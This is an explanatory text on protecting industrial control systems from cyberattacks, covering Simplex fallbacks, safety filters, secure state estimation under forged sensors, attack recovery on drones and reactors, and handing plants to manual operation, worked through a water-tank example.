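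Because its margins are small, the method interferes little but relies heavily on accurate positions. Mehmood and colleagues ran a version that allows for bounded sensor noise, and its check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. A forged position, however, can be wrong by any amount. If an intruder shifted one aircraft's reported position by 1,500 feet, the module could approve a plan that ended in a collision.

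### Changing a command instead of switching

A decision module can also alter an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose, in each cycle, the command u closest to the requested command u_des:

minimise (u − u_des)², subject to dm/dt + αm ≥ 0.

Here m is the remaining margin and α is a constant that engineers choose. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

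The rate limit that the tank's pump applies to every command is a filter of this kind. The margin is m = 4.5 − h, where h is the level, and α is one fifth per minute. If customers draw nothing, pumping at a rate q shrinks the margin by 6q metres a minute, so the condition becomes q ≤ (4.5 − h)/30, which is the limit described earlier. The filter reduces a higher request to this limit instead of refusing it.

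Hobbs and colleagues favour filters because they act more smoothly, whereas repeated switching between two controllers can wear out equipment. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say filters have the same problem, because small fluctuations near the boundary can rapidly turn the constraint on and off. They add that the calculation may fail to find a permitted command in time. Neither objection matters much for the tank, because an error of 0.02 metres in the level changes the limit by less than 0.001 cubic metres a second, and the calculation is a single division.

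Filters also have a weakness against tampering: they leave a compromised controller in charge, so an intruder can do anything the constraint does not rule out. The intruder could start and stop the tank's pump every few seconds until the motor failed, without ever raising the water above 4.5 metres. A filter is therefore a reasonable response to weak suspicion, but a switch to the simpler controller is warranted when there is strong evidence that an intruder has taken over the main one.

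### From faults to attacks

Engineers first used Simplex to protect against design errors and faults. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to protect against attacks after the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. Stuxnet took motors that normally run at 807 to 1,210 hertz up to 1,410 hertz, down to 2 hertz, and then up to 1,604 hertz, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

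Early Simplex designs ran all three components as software on one computer, so an intruder with administrator rights could have disabled the fallback. A later version moved the fallback and the decision module to a separate chip. The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) keeps this separation and also has the chip monitor how long the main computer takes to run its control program.

Control programs are usually short and repeat the same steps, so their running time hardly varies. In S3A, the main computer sends the chip a message when the control program starts and another when it ends. The computer also sends messages while idle, which makes it harder for an intruder to run other code between control cycles. If a message comes too early or too late, the chip switches to the fallback controller.

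Mohan and colleagues tested S3A on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep upright. The controller ran 50 times a second, and each run took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds. The chip accepted running times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. To imitate malicious code, the researchers added loops of arithmetic, and even the shortest loop pushed the running time out of this range. The chip would therefore detect such code within 5.7 microseconds. The 0.6 microseconds given in the abstract is the smallest change in running time that the chip can detect, not the time it takes to detect malicious code.

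For comparison, the researchers took over the controller and applied full voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest. An ordinary Simplex module, which monitored only the rod and the cart, took five control cycles (100 milliseconds) to react.

Saving a tenth of a second would keep only 0.3 millimetres of water out of the tank. The greater benefit of a timing check is that it can reveal foreign code before that code sends a harmful command, whereas a water-level check works only after the level changes.

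The test was easy because the researchers had not tried to hide the added loops and had switched off interrupts that would have made the timing less regular. An intruder who changed only a setting, such as the tank's target level, would probably not change the running time. The decision module would still check the plant's state, but only against limits that engineers had thought of. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that a module that did not monitor motor speeds would have let Stuxnet's commands through.

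### Restart, Simplex and dual redundancy compared

Besides switching to a fallback, a system can take control from a compromised program by restarting the controller from a clean copy, or by alternating between two identical controllers and restarting each while the other works. Al Maruf and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated car that used adaptive cruise control to follow another. The cars started 3 units apart, and the gap had to stay above 2 units. The controller acted ten times a second.

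| Method | What happened in each cycle | Largest loss of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic restart | 0.5 s compromised, 0.5 s off | 0.115 |
| Dual redundancy | 0.5 s compromised, 0.5 s switching | 0.115 |
| Periodic restart, then a safety controller | 0.3 s compromised, 0.1 s off, 0.1 s under the safety controller | 0.132 |
| Restart after a crash | 0.3 s compromised, 0.1 s off, 0.2 s normal | 0.09 |
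| Simplex | Random failure, then fallback once the gap was below 2.9 | 0.13 |

All the methods kept the car safe, and the differences between them are small compared with the available margin of 1. These differences also depend on the timings chosen for each method, so the ranking might change on another plant.

Periodic restart worked on the car even though the simulated attacker controlled it whenever the controller was on. The car slowed down by itself during each restart, which undid the damage. Restarts would have the same effect on the tank only if the pump were off at least 60% of the time, because pumping at full rate for the other 40% supplies exactly what customers draw. The utility would then have no spare capacity to refill the tank.

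Al Maruf and colleagues conclude that Simplex, including S3A, is unsuitable for systems under attack. Their simulation does not support this, because they tested Simplex with a random failure and no attacker. They base the conclusion on an earlier argument that an intruder can exploit a weakness common to all of a system's controllers. This is a serious problem if the fallback shares the main controller's software, but S3A puts the fallback on separate hardware to avoid it. The whole comparison also assumes that nobody forges the sensor readings, so it does not help in choosing a method for cases where someone does.

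### More than one fallback

A single fallback may be safe in only part of the plant's operating range. For example, stopping the pump is right when the tank is nearly full, but steady pumping is better when the tank is nearly empty.

Jäger and colleagues propose a decision module that chooses among several verified fallback controllers for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. Before the robot sets out, engineers calculate the positions and headings from which each fallback can bring it back, separately for gentle and sharp bends. On the road, the module looks up the bends ahead and uses only the calculations that apply to them. The advanced controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback could recover the robot from its predicted position. Otherwise, the module hands control to the last fallback that qualified. It can later switch only to a fallback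 that recovers faster, which prevents it from switching back and forth indefinitely.

The team tested the design in simulation and on a real robot, whose advanced controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed within its limit when they injected faults. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The trials covered faults and a badly behaved controller, but not forged positions. Choosing a fallback also creates a new dependence on the sensors. If an intruder makes a full tank look empty, the module will choose to keep pumping.

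In safe mode, the usual fallback in spaceflight, a satellite turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. This prevents damage but stops the mission. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recovery systems, which step in to prevent one particular violation, from reversionary systems, which hand over to a simpler controller that can complete the mission. On the tank, stopping the pump resembles safe mode. A controller that starts the pump at 2.5 metres and stops it at 4 metres is reversionary, because customers still get water.

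The spacecraft team flew a neural network on a small satellite to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target, the network turned the sensor away and stopped meeting the pointing requirement about 1,250 seconds into the test. A separate statistical model, applied to the flight data, predicted worsening performance from about 900 seconds. That warning of nearly six minutes would be long enough for many handovers, but this is only one case. The team left its results on the switching and filtering systems for a later paper, so the flight is better evidence for the early warning than for the handover.

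### A fallback that reads the same sensor

The main weakness of a fallback is that it may depend on the same false data as the controller it replaces. Suppose the level reading freezes at 2.9 metres while the pump is running at full rate. A residual test raises an alarm after a minute, and the decision module hands control to the fallback that stops the pump at 4 metres. The fallback still receives a reading of 2.9 metres, so it keeps the pump running. The tank overflows after the same 11 minutes, although the alarm, the handover and the fallback all worked as designed.

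S3A also has this weakness, because a single interface reads the pendulum's sensors and passes the readings to the advanced controller, the fallback controller and the decision module. An attacker who forged the readings at that interface would give all three false data.

A larger safety margin does not solve the problem. Allowing for an error of 0.05 metres would lower the tank's switching level only slightly, from 4.46 to 4.41 metres, but allowing for a forged error of 1.5 metres would lower it to 2.96 metres, which is below the tank's normal operating level.

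The fallback therefore needs an input that the intruder cannot reach, such as the float switch suggested earlier for checking commands. If the switch cuts the pump's power directly, detection and decision take almost no time, and the only delay left is the minute the pump takes to stop. The switch can then sit at 4.82 metres instead of 4.46, or at 4.70 if it has to protect the tank when customers draw no water. A second float lower down can restart the pump, so the two floats can keep water supplied without any level reading.

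Floats can jam, so operators should occasionally lift them by hand to check that the pump responds. They could also add a pressure switch at the bottom of the tank, which would still work if sediment built up on a float.

The fallback's computer, if it has one, must be as independent as its sensor, with a different operating system and different passwords from the main controller's. Mohan and colleagues assume that only authorised engineers can change the separate chip, and that they cannot do so remotely. They suggest that a finished product could use a chip whose circuits nobody can alter. The fallback also needs its own connection to the pump, or an intruder could block its stop command.

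Auto GCAS's designers required it to stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed, because with a failed navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule is sensible with a pilot on board, but in an unattended plant, an intruder could use a similar rule to switch off the protection by making the fallback's inputs look faulty. Losing a trusted input there should instead trigger the plant's default action, such as steady pumping.

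### What a deterministic fallback guarantees

Engineers usually want a fallback to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. Operators can then learn what it will do, and a test it passes today will have the same result tomorrow. If it is also small, engineers can test it completely. The output of the tank's on-off fallback depends only on the level, measured from 0 to 5 metres to the nearest centimetre, and whether the pump is running. That makes 501 × 2 = 1,002 cases, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

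A deterministic controller can still be hard to verify. Hobbs and colleagues note in their spacecraft study that a trained neural network is typically deterministic. But a network with ten inputs, each with 501 possible values, has about 10²⁷ input combinations, far too many to check one by one.

A deterministic controller can still produce the wrong output when its input is false. The fallback that kept pumping at a reading of 2.9 metres would pass all 1,002 tests. An intruder who knows the rule can also predict which false reading will keep the pump on.

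Engineers can find this problem by simulating the tank together with the fallback, falsifying each input in turn, and checking the water level instead of the fallback's output. The fallback that relies on the level reading fails as soon as the reading freezes at 2.9 metres. With two floats, a forged level reading has no effect, but the tank still overflows if the upper float sticks in its low position, which would justify the cost of the pressure switch.

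## Steering the plant to safety with corrupted signals

Some plants cannot simply stop and have no sensor that, like the tank's float switch, is beyond an intruder's reach. Many drones, for example, land automatically when something fails. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that a drone that lands as soon as it detects an attack may come down somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker. In such plants, the control system has to estimate the plant's true state from partly false signals and use that estimate to move the plant somewhere safe.

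### How many false sensors a system can outvote

Suppose the tank has three level sensors and the water stands at 3.00 metres. If an intruder changes one reading to 2.50, the other two still agree on 3.00, and the system can discard the false one. If the intruder changes two readings this way, the majority is wrong. Even a system designed to allow for two false sensors cannot determine whether the 3.00 is false or both of the 2.50s are.

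Most plants have sensors that measure different things, so a simple vote is impossible. Control theorists call the general problem secure state estimation, which means finding the true state when an unknown subset of the sensors gives false readings. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe the plant by

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t),

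where x is the state, u the commands and y the readings of p sensors. The attacker chooses up to s sensors and adds any error e to their readings. The defender knows s but not which sensors the attacker chose.

A group of sensors determines the state if only one state could have produced its readings over time. For example, position readings are enough to work out both a car's position and its speed, but speed readings alone don't show where it started. If an attacker can corrupt up to s sensors, the system can always recover the true state as long as the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2s were removed. Otherwise, the attacker can make recovery impossible.

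To see why, suppose that two states both fit the data. Each contradicts at most s sensors, so at least p − 2s sensors agree with both. If every group of p − 2s sensors is enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. But if some group of p − 2s sensors cannot distinguish two states, the attacker can make s of the other 2s sensors report the alternative state while the remaining s report the real one. Nothing in the data then shows which s sensors are false.

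One level sensor is enough to determine the tank's level, so the condition becomes p ≥ 2s + 1. The tank needs three level sensors to withstand one false reading, and five to withstand two. No choice of sensors can remove this limit entirely. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) notes that the state cannot be reconstructed correctly once the attacker controls half the sensors or more.

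*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to an attacker who corrupts s sensors and also alters the commands to r actuators. After any 2s sensors are removed, the remaining sensors must still determine the state, even when the inputs from any 2r actuators are unknown.

### Two meanings of "sparse observable"

Researchers call systems that pass this kind of test "sparse observable", but they define the k in "k-sparse observable" differently. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), as in the work of Tan and colleagues, a system is k-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine its state after any k are removed. Withstanding s false sensors then requires 2s-sparse observability. In *Secure State Estimation* (2015), k is the smallest number for which every group of k sensors determines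 the state. Withstanding s false sensors out of p then requires k to be no larger than p − 2s. A tank with three level sensors is 2-sparse observable by the first definition and 1-sparse observable by the second. By either definition, it can withstand one false sensor.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, counts the sensors removed but concludes that s-sparse observability is enough, so a system might recover its state even with most of its sensors under attack. This appears to contradict the condition above, but the proof shows only that the true state is on a list of candidates, one for each possible choice of attacked sensors. If the tank's three sensors read 2.50, 2.70 and 3.00 metres and two may be false, all three levels are on the list. Liu acknowledges that the list alone does not reveal which candidate is true.

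Liu proposes two ways to choose among the candidates. The first is to pick one that appears more than once. If two of four level sensors are false, the true level appears twice, so this works when the false readings differ. If the intruder sets both to 2.50, there is a tie. The second is to discard candidates that break the plant's equations from one step to the next. This would rule out a level that stays frozen while the pump fills the tank, but not one that is always half a metre too low.

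In one numerical test, Liu's methods found the true state of a system with four of its six sensors under attack. The false signals were constants and waves that bore little relation to the plant or to each other. Liu considers a coordinated deception very hard, because the attacker must know the system's matrices and produce false readings that fit them. But Tan and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who picks a false starting state and computes the readings it would have produced. Liu's methods are therefore useful against faults and clumsy attacks, but a system that must withstand a well-informed intruder still needs to meet the 2s condition.

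### Commands that are safe for every candidate

As with the suspected leak, the controller can look for a command that is tolerable whichever candidate is true. If the tank's sensors leave two possible levels, 1 metre and 4.2 metres, full pumping could overflow the tank in under 5 minutes, and stopping the pump could empty it in about 8. Pumping at 0.02 cubic metres a second keeps the level steady in both cases, as long as demand does not change.

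Tan and colleagues use this idea in a filter like the one on the tank's pump, but with a condition for each candidate:

h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x) for every candidate x,

where h is the margin to a safety limit. In their test γ was 0.05, so no command could use up more than 5% of any candidate's margin in one step.

A simulated vehicle had eight sensors, two for each of its two position coordinates and two velocities. All four quantities had to stay between −4 and 4. The attacker falsified three sensors, and the system found four states consistent with the readings but could not determine which was true. The filter still kept both the real path and the attacker's false one within the limits, and changed the requested commands only when necessary.

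The guarantee holds only while some command is safe for every candidate. If the tank might be either almost full or almost empty and demand is changing, no pumping rate may be safe. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of sensors, because the system checks every set of sensors that might be under attack. There are 56 ways to choose 3 sensors out of 8, but about 30 million ways to choose 10 out of 30. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) studies how to compute a safe command faster, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the filter to nonlinear plants.

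### Rolling the model forward

When too many sensors give false readings, the system can estimate the plant's current state from one saved before the attack. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a system that periodically saves a correct estimate of the plant's state, called a checkpoint, in secure storage. After an alarm, the system discards the suspect data recorded since the last trusted checkpoint. It then applies the plant's model to that checkpoint, step by step, until it reaches the present, a method called roll-forward recovery. An earlier study cited in the paper found that, when readings were false, this method predicted the state of a linear plant better than a Kalman filter did.

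On the tank, the slow drift of 0.021 metres a minute took the cumulative test about 50 minutes to detect. The level sensor still reads 3.00 metres at that point. If the flow readings are genuine, the system can start from the level before the attack and add up the flows since then:

3.00 + 50 × 0.021 = 4.05 metres.

It can then switch off the pump, and customers will bring the level back to 3 metres in about 9 minutes.

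This works only if the system goes back to a reading from before the attack. If it assumes that the attack began ten minutes before the alarm, it will trust the false reading of 3.00 from minute 40 and calculate a present level of 3.21, which is 84 centimetres too low. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 papers, stresses that recovery depends on knowing when an attack started as well as which sensors it affected, but identifies only one paper that addresses the timing.

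Going back further avoids false data but gives errors in the model more time to accumulate. If the measured demand is wrong by 5%, the estimate drifts by 0.6 centimetres a minute and is off by 30 centimetres after 50 minutes. If the outlet has no flow meter and engineers' guess at demand is wrong by 25%, the error reaches 1.5 metres in the same time, and the tank could be half full or already overflowing.

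Errors can grow much faster in a vehicle. If a drone's model has a constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.1 × t² metres, which is 5 metres after 10 seconds and 45 metres after 30.

The plant therefore has to reach a state with plenty of margin while the estimate is still accurate enough to guide it there, which adds another limit to the time budget. For the tank, a good target is 2.5 metres, halfway between empty and overflowing. The estimate would take about seven hours from the last trusted reading to drift by 2.5 metres with the 5% error, but only 83 minutes with the poor guess at demand.

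### Repairing the signal or changing the controller

Lu and colleagues divide recovery methods into two kinds. In shallow recovery, the system repairs or replaces the false signal and keeps its usual controller. In deep recovery, it switches to a controller dedicated to returning the plant to a safe or normal state. They found more papers on shallow recovery than on deep recovery.

In the tank example, shallow recovery would give the usual controller the calculated level of 4.05 metres instead of the false reading of 3.00. That controller might still fill the tank further because electricity is cheap at night. Deep recovery would switch control of the pump to a controller whose only task is to lower the level.

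Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, developed a deep method that removes the corrupted data, estimates the present state and predicts which states the plant can reach. Lu and colleagues express the last step as an optimisation problem, in which the recovery controller chooses a sequence of commands that

minimises a cost J(x₁, …, x_T, u₀, …, u_T),

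subject to x₀ = the estimated present state,

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t at every step,

x_t within the safety limits at every step,

and x_T within the target range.

A solution is a complete plan for reaching the target by time T without breaking a limit. *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear objective with a quadratic one to make the plant's path smoother. It compared the two versions and a shallow method on five systems, including an electric motor and a quadrotor, under biased, delayed and replayed readings.

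A plan computed this way depends on an accurate starting estimate. If the tank's controller starts from 3.21 metres when the real level is 4.05, every step of the plan may satisfy the limits in the calculation while the real tank overflows. Lu and colleagues still expect deep recovery to be sounder, because it aims for a safe state. They also warn that all the papers they surveyed assume that the recovery software itself is secure. An intruder who can alter a checkpoint can choose where the roll-forward calculation begins.

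### Trials on drones and rovers

Dash and colleagues tested how much it helps to keep using the sensors that are not under attack. Their system, DeLorean, monitors how much each estimated quantity, such as height or speed, changes between readings, and flags the corresponding sensor as suspect if the change is abnormally large twice in a row. It then projects forward only the quantities that depend on suspect sensors, takes the rest from live readings, and gives the combined estimate to a recovery controller.

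The researchers compared DeLorean with three other methods on a simulated drone and a simulated ground rover, running 100 missions per method on each vehicle. They falsified readings from one to five of these sensor types: GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors replace the readings | PID-Piper, a learned controller | Recovery controller, all sensors ignored | DeLorean |
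|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

The shallow method, which replaces sensor readings with software predictions, failed completely once three types of sensor gave false readings. Ignoring every sensor was more robust but discarded genuine readings. With one type of sensor under attack, this approach lengthened missions by 14.5%, compared with 2.4% for DeLorean. With all five types under attack, the two methods performed identically because DeLorean had no genuine readings left to use.

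During a real drone's take-off, the researchers falsified its GPS and accelerometer readings. The recovery controller that ignored all sensors made it climb to 18 metres instead of 10, even though the barometer was still accurate. After another attack during the descent, the drone landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of the planned path during the first attack and landed it at its destination. In tests on four real vehicles, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack, and 80% with all five under attack. No vehicle crashed in these tests.

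The test conditions help explain the surprisingly high success rate of about 80% with no genuine sensors. Each attack had a range of at most 200 metres, and those on the real drone lasted 20 to 30 seconds, so the model did not have to replace the sensors for long. There were no obstacles, and Dash and colleagues produced the false readings in software instead of physically interfering with the sensors.

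DeLorean relies on attacks being detected within a limited time. In the tests, a gradual GPS attack escaped detection for up to 15 to 18 seconds, depending on the vehicle, so DeLorean records the vehicle's history in windows slightly longer than that. After an alarm, it discards the current window and starts from the one before. An attack that stays hidden for longer than a window could contaminate both windows. The tank would need windows of more than 50 minutes to deal with the slow drift described above, and no window would be long enough for an intruder who removes the noise and never triggers the alarm.

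### Self-healing control on a simulated reactor

Yoo, Mohler and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Healing Control of Nuclear Power Plants Under False Data Injection Attacks*, combined shallow and deep recovery on a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. They falsified readings of the water level in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor turns water into steam for the turbine. If a false reading makes the level appear too high, the controller may supply too little water to remove the heat.

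The design has three parts. A detector looks for false data. When it finds some, device-level control keeps the water-level controller running on an inferred value instead of the sensor's reading. If that is unavailable, system-level control uses another controller, which is not under attack, to bring the plant back to a safe state. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, detects the false data and infers the replacement value. System-level control uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

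The strategy returned the simulated plant to normal operation under various false-data attacks. Trying to repair the signal first is sensible because it disturbs the plant less than changing how another part of it operates. But the inferred level is only as reliable as the signals the autoencoder uses, so an intruder who also falsified the related flows and pressures could make a wrong level look right. The system-level controller avoids relying on the compromised controller, but a policy learned by trial and error is much harder to verify than the simple fallbacks engineers normally want for this role. The study shows that the combination can work when the attack affects one known variable, which is weaker evidence for a plant whose operators do not know how much the intruder has compromised.

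### When the intruder alters the commands

All these methods assume that the plant carries out the recovery controller's commands. An intruder who controls the tank's pump can keep it running even if the system's estimate of the level is exact. Lu and colleagues found little work on attacks against actuators.

*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) presents a controller that prioritizes performance while the plant is far from its safety limits and shifts toward safety as the plant approaches them. The paper demonstrates the controller on a simulated attack on a quadrotor's motor and leaves sensor attacks, alone or combined with actuator attacks, to later work. Because the strength of the controller's reaction depends on how close the plant is to its limits, false sensor readings could make it react too late.

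Another approach is to move the plant to a state where the compromised actuator can do no harm. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) describes the plant as a set of states linked by events, such as "part arrives" or "pusher extends". After an attack, the supervising program must steer the plant into a "robust region", which contains no unsafe states and no states where the intruder can use the compromised actuators. The route must also avoid both kinds of state, even if events outside the program's control divert the plant.

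They applied this to a model of a small training factory. A conveyor carries red and blue parts past two pushers. The first pushes red parts into one buffer, the second pushes blue parts into another, and a gripper stores them by colour. If an intruder who controls the first pusher pushes a blue part into the red buffer, the program stops the gripper from storing it as red and sends it for manual sorting. From then on, the gripper takes every new part off the conveyor before it reaches the pushers. The intruder can no longer misdirect new parts, and the factory keeps running, though more slowly.

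In the model, the factory could recover if the intruder controlled either one of the pushers, but not if the intruder controlled both. If a red part is waiting at the first pusher when the intruder triggers the second, the factory can reach the robust region only by using the first pusher, which the intruder also controls.

Oliveira and colleagues do not assume that anyone has removed the intruder, or that the plant has a fallback controller immune to attack. But their method requires the program to detect each forbidden action as soon as it happens, and engineers must define the robust region in advance. Such a region may be hard to find in a plant where every useful state depends on a compromised actuator.

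A separately controlled valve could limit the tank's inflow to 0.02 cubic metres a second. The intruder could then run the pump at any speed without raising the level, as long as customers drew the usual amount. The intruder could still stop the pump, but staff would have 25 minutes to start a spare by hand before the tank ran dry.

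## Handing control to people

Automatic fallbacks handle only the situations that engineers foresaw. If both of the tank's floats jam, or an intruder keeps restarting the pump, a person has to take over. Emergency plans usually call this "going to manual control". The phrase can mean three different arrangements, and an intruder can interfere with some much more easily than others.

### Three arrangements that people call manual control

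- **Manual commands through the same computers.** An operator in the control room switches off the autonomous controller and sets the pump's rate on a screen. The screen, the network and the pump's own controller all stay in use, so an intruder who controls any of them can show the operator a false level or change the command on its way.
- **Local operation at the equipment.** A worker at the tank reads the level through a glass tube on its side and works the pump with a switch in the motor's power supply. An intruder on the network can't affect either.
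- **Supervised conventional automation.** A simple controller, such as the pair of floats, runs the pump while a person watches and can stop it.

When an Airbus pilot flies by hand, the commands still go through the same computers as the autopilot's, because the sidestick has no mechanical link to the control surfaces. This kind of manual control works well after many faults. But if a water utility's cyberattack plan includes the instruction "switch to manual" and staff respond by pressing a button on the usual screen, they remove the autonomous controller but leave the intruder in the system.

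### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They took over the operators' workstations and used the companies' control software to open circuit breakers at substations. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands to some of the substations, so the operators could not have closed those breakers remotely even after regaining their workstations. Archer News' *What you might see if you were inside the Ukraine power attack* (2016) reported an expert's view that the attackers may also have prevented operators from seeing conditions on the grid.

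Manual commands from the control room were therefore no use. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. The task suited local operation because closing a breaker is a single action, the breaker then stays closed, and a few hours without electricity did no lasting damage to the grid. But two months later, US investigators reported that all three companies were still running under constrained operations.

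Attackers can also plan for the crews' arrival. MIT's cybersecurity research group, CAMS (2020), describes a scenario based on Crashoverride, the malware used against Kyiv's grid in 2016. The malware opens the breakers, blocks the operators' view of the grid, and puts the protective relays on standby, so they no longer open a breaker when the current is too high. If a crew then closes the breakers by hand, as crews did in 2015, excessive current can damage equipment and prolong the blackout.

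This is a training scenario for operators, not a record of actual damage, but it shows a real gap in local operation. A worker at a breaker can see whether it is open but may not be able to tell whether its protection works. At the tank, a worker who starts the pump by hand should first lift the upper float to check that it still cuts the power.

### What local operation requires

The worker needs an instrument that does not depend on the suspect system. A glass tube or a measuring rod is enough for a water tank, but many quantities, such as the acidity of water or the temperature inside a reactor, cannot be measured so simply. For these, the utility has to buy a separate instrument in advance and keep it calibrated.

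The worker must also be able to reach the equipment and move it. Some motorised valves have no handwheel. A door lock that checks badges over the office network may stop working when the operator isolates the plant.

The number of people needed depends on how they run the plant. If a worker switches the tank's pump on at 2.5 metres and off at 4, filling takes about 8 minutes and draining 12.5, so the pump must be switched about 140 times a day. Someone must always be there, and covering the 168 hours in a week takes five people working 40 hours each for one tank. If the worker instead sets the pump to match demand and is wrong by 10%, the level changes by only 0.012 metres a minute. The tank would then take nearly three hours to rise the 2 metres from its normal level to overflowing, so one person could look after several tanks. But demand varies by much more than 10% over a day, and someone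 would have to adjust the pump each time it changed.

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task deprives people of the practice they need to take over when the automation fails. They then have to use rarely practiced skills to control a plant that is already behaving abnormally. If a plant has five shift crews and needs manual control once every two years, each crew takes over about once a decade.

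The last condition is time. The whole human response has to fit within the time budget:

t_detect + t_decide + t_travel + t_act < time budget.

Suppose the tank's alarm sounds after 1 minute, the operator takes 5 minutes to decide, a worker needs 20 minutes to drive to the site, and opening the building and working the switch takes another 2. The total is 28 minutes, but at full pumping the tank overflows in 11. Stopping the pump remotely would not gain enough time, because normal demand would empty the tank in 25 minutes. A person can take over this tank safely only if automatic control keeps its level within safe limits until they arrive.

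### What nuclear operators do during a suspected attack

Researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) study control-room crews on reactor simulators at Halden. In a pilot study described in IFE's *Humans in incident response* (2020), an operator knew the reactor's normal behavior well enough to notice that something was wrong during an attack, but did not suspect a cyberattack. When the researchers said there might be one, the operator began to doubt other information about the plant too. Operators could still bring the plant to a safe state with the existing safety procedures, although the control room had little information on the condition of its own computer systems.

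*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports a later experiment on whether a warning changes how operators work. Eight operators each worked alone through four scenarios with faults that could have been technical or malicious, such as a pump that would not start or a wrong water level in a steam generator. Before the last two scenarios, the researchers warned them of a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to the operators' ratings of their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation. Three operators raised the possibility of an attack, in 4 of the 16 runs after the warning, while none did so in the 16 runs before it.

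With only eight participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that a general warning makes some operators consider an attack without making them less able to run the plant. Even with the warning, nobody mentioned an attack in three quarters of the runs.

Nystad also reports interviews with 20 operators and operations managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. Three of the crews would first assume a technical failure. Two would suspect something else if unrelated systems failed together, and one would if the mouse pointer moved on its own. All four would report the problem, monitor the plant and follow their existing operating procedures, since they had no procedures for cyberattacks. They would put the plant in a safe condition and leave the diagnosis for later.

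These crews followed much the same rule as an automatic downgrade, which also takes effect before anyone knows the cause. But engineers wrote the crews' procedures for faults, and a procedure that begins with "check the water level" can mislead a crew if an intruder has forged the reading. The crews also worked in mostly analogue control rooms, which gave them independent instruments that a fully digital plant may lack.

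Operators do not always see stopping as the cautious choice. *Paralyzed or Compromised* (2024) examines the choice electricity operators faced during the Sunburst attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network-management software. Operators could keep running systems that an intruder might control, or contain the attack by paralysing systems that customers depended on. Unlike a reactor crew, which can usually shut down and cool the reactor, a grid operator who shuts down causes a blackout.

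Air traffic controllers cannot simply stop working, because aircraft already in the air have to land. Nystad describes a tabletop exercise in which five Norwegian controllers saw increasingly strange radar pictures. In one scenario, three aircraft showed clearly wrong altitudes and two targets appeared to be on a collision course, yet the controllers still suspected a technical problem. They suspected an attack only in the last scenario, in which aircraft jumped to earlier positions and the intruders displayed a message. From then on, they worked to let the aircraft land on their own. The controllers had no experience of cyberattacks, which appears to be common. When Hagl et al. tested an attack simulator at the air traffic control centre in Malmö, the participants had worked for 18 years on average, and none had received training specific to cyberattacks on air traffic management.

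### How many plants could run by hand

The best recent figures come from the ninth annual survey of industrial security by SANS (2026), an organisation that trains security staff. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control systems. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

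Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised the company's whole office network. 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated OT systems, and 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls.

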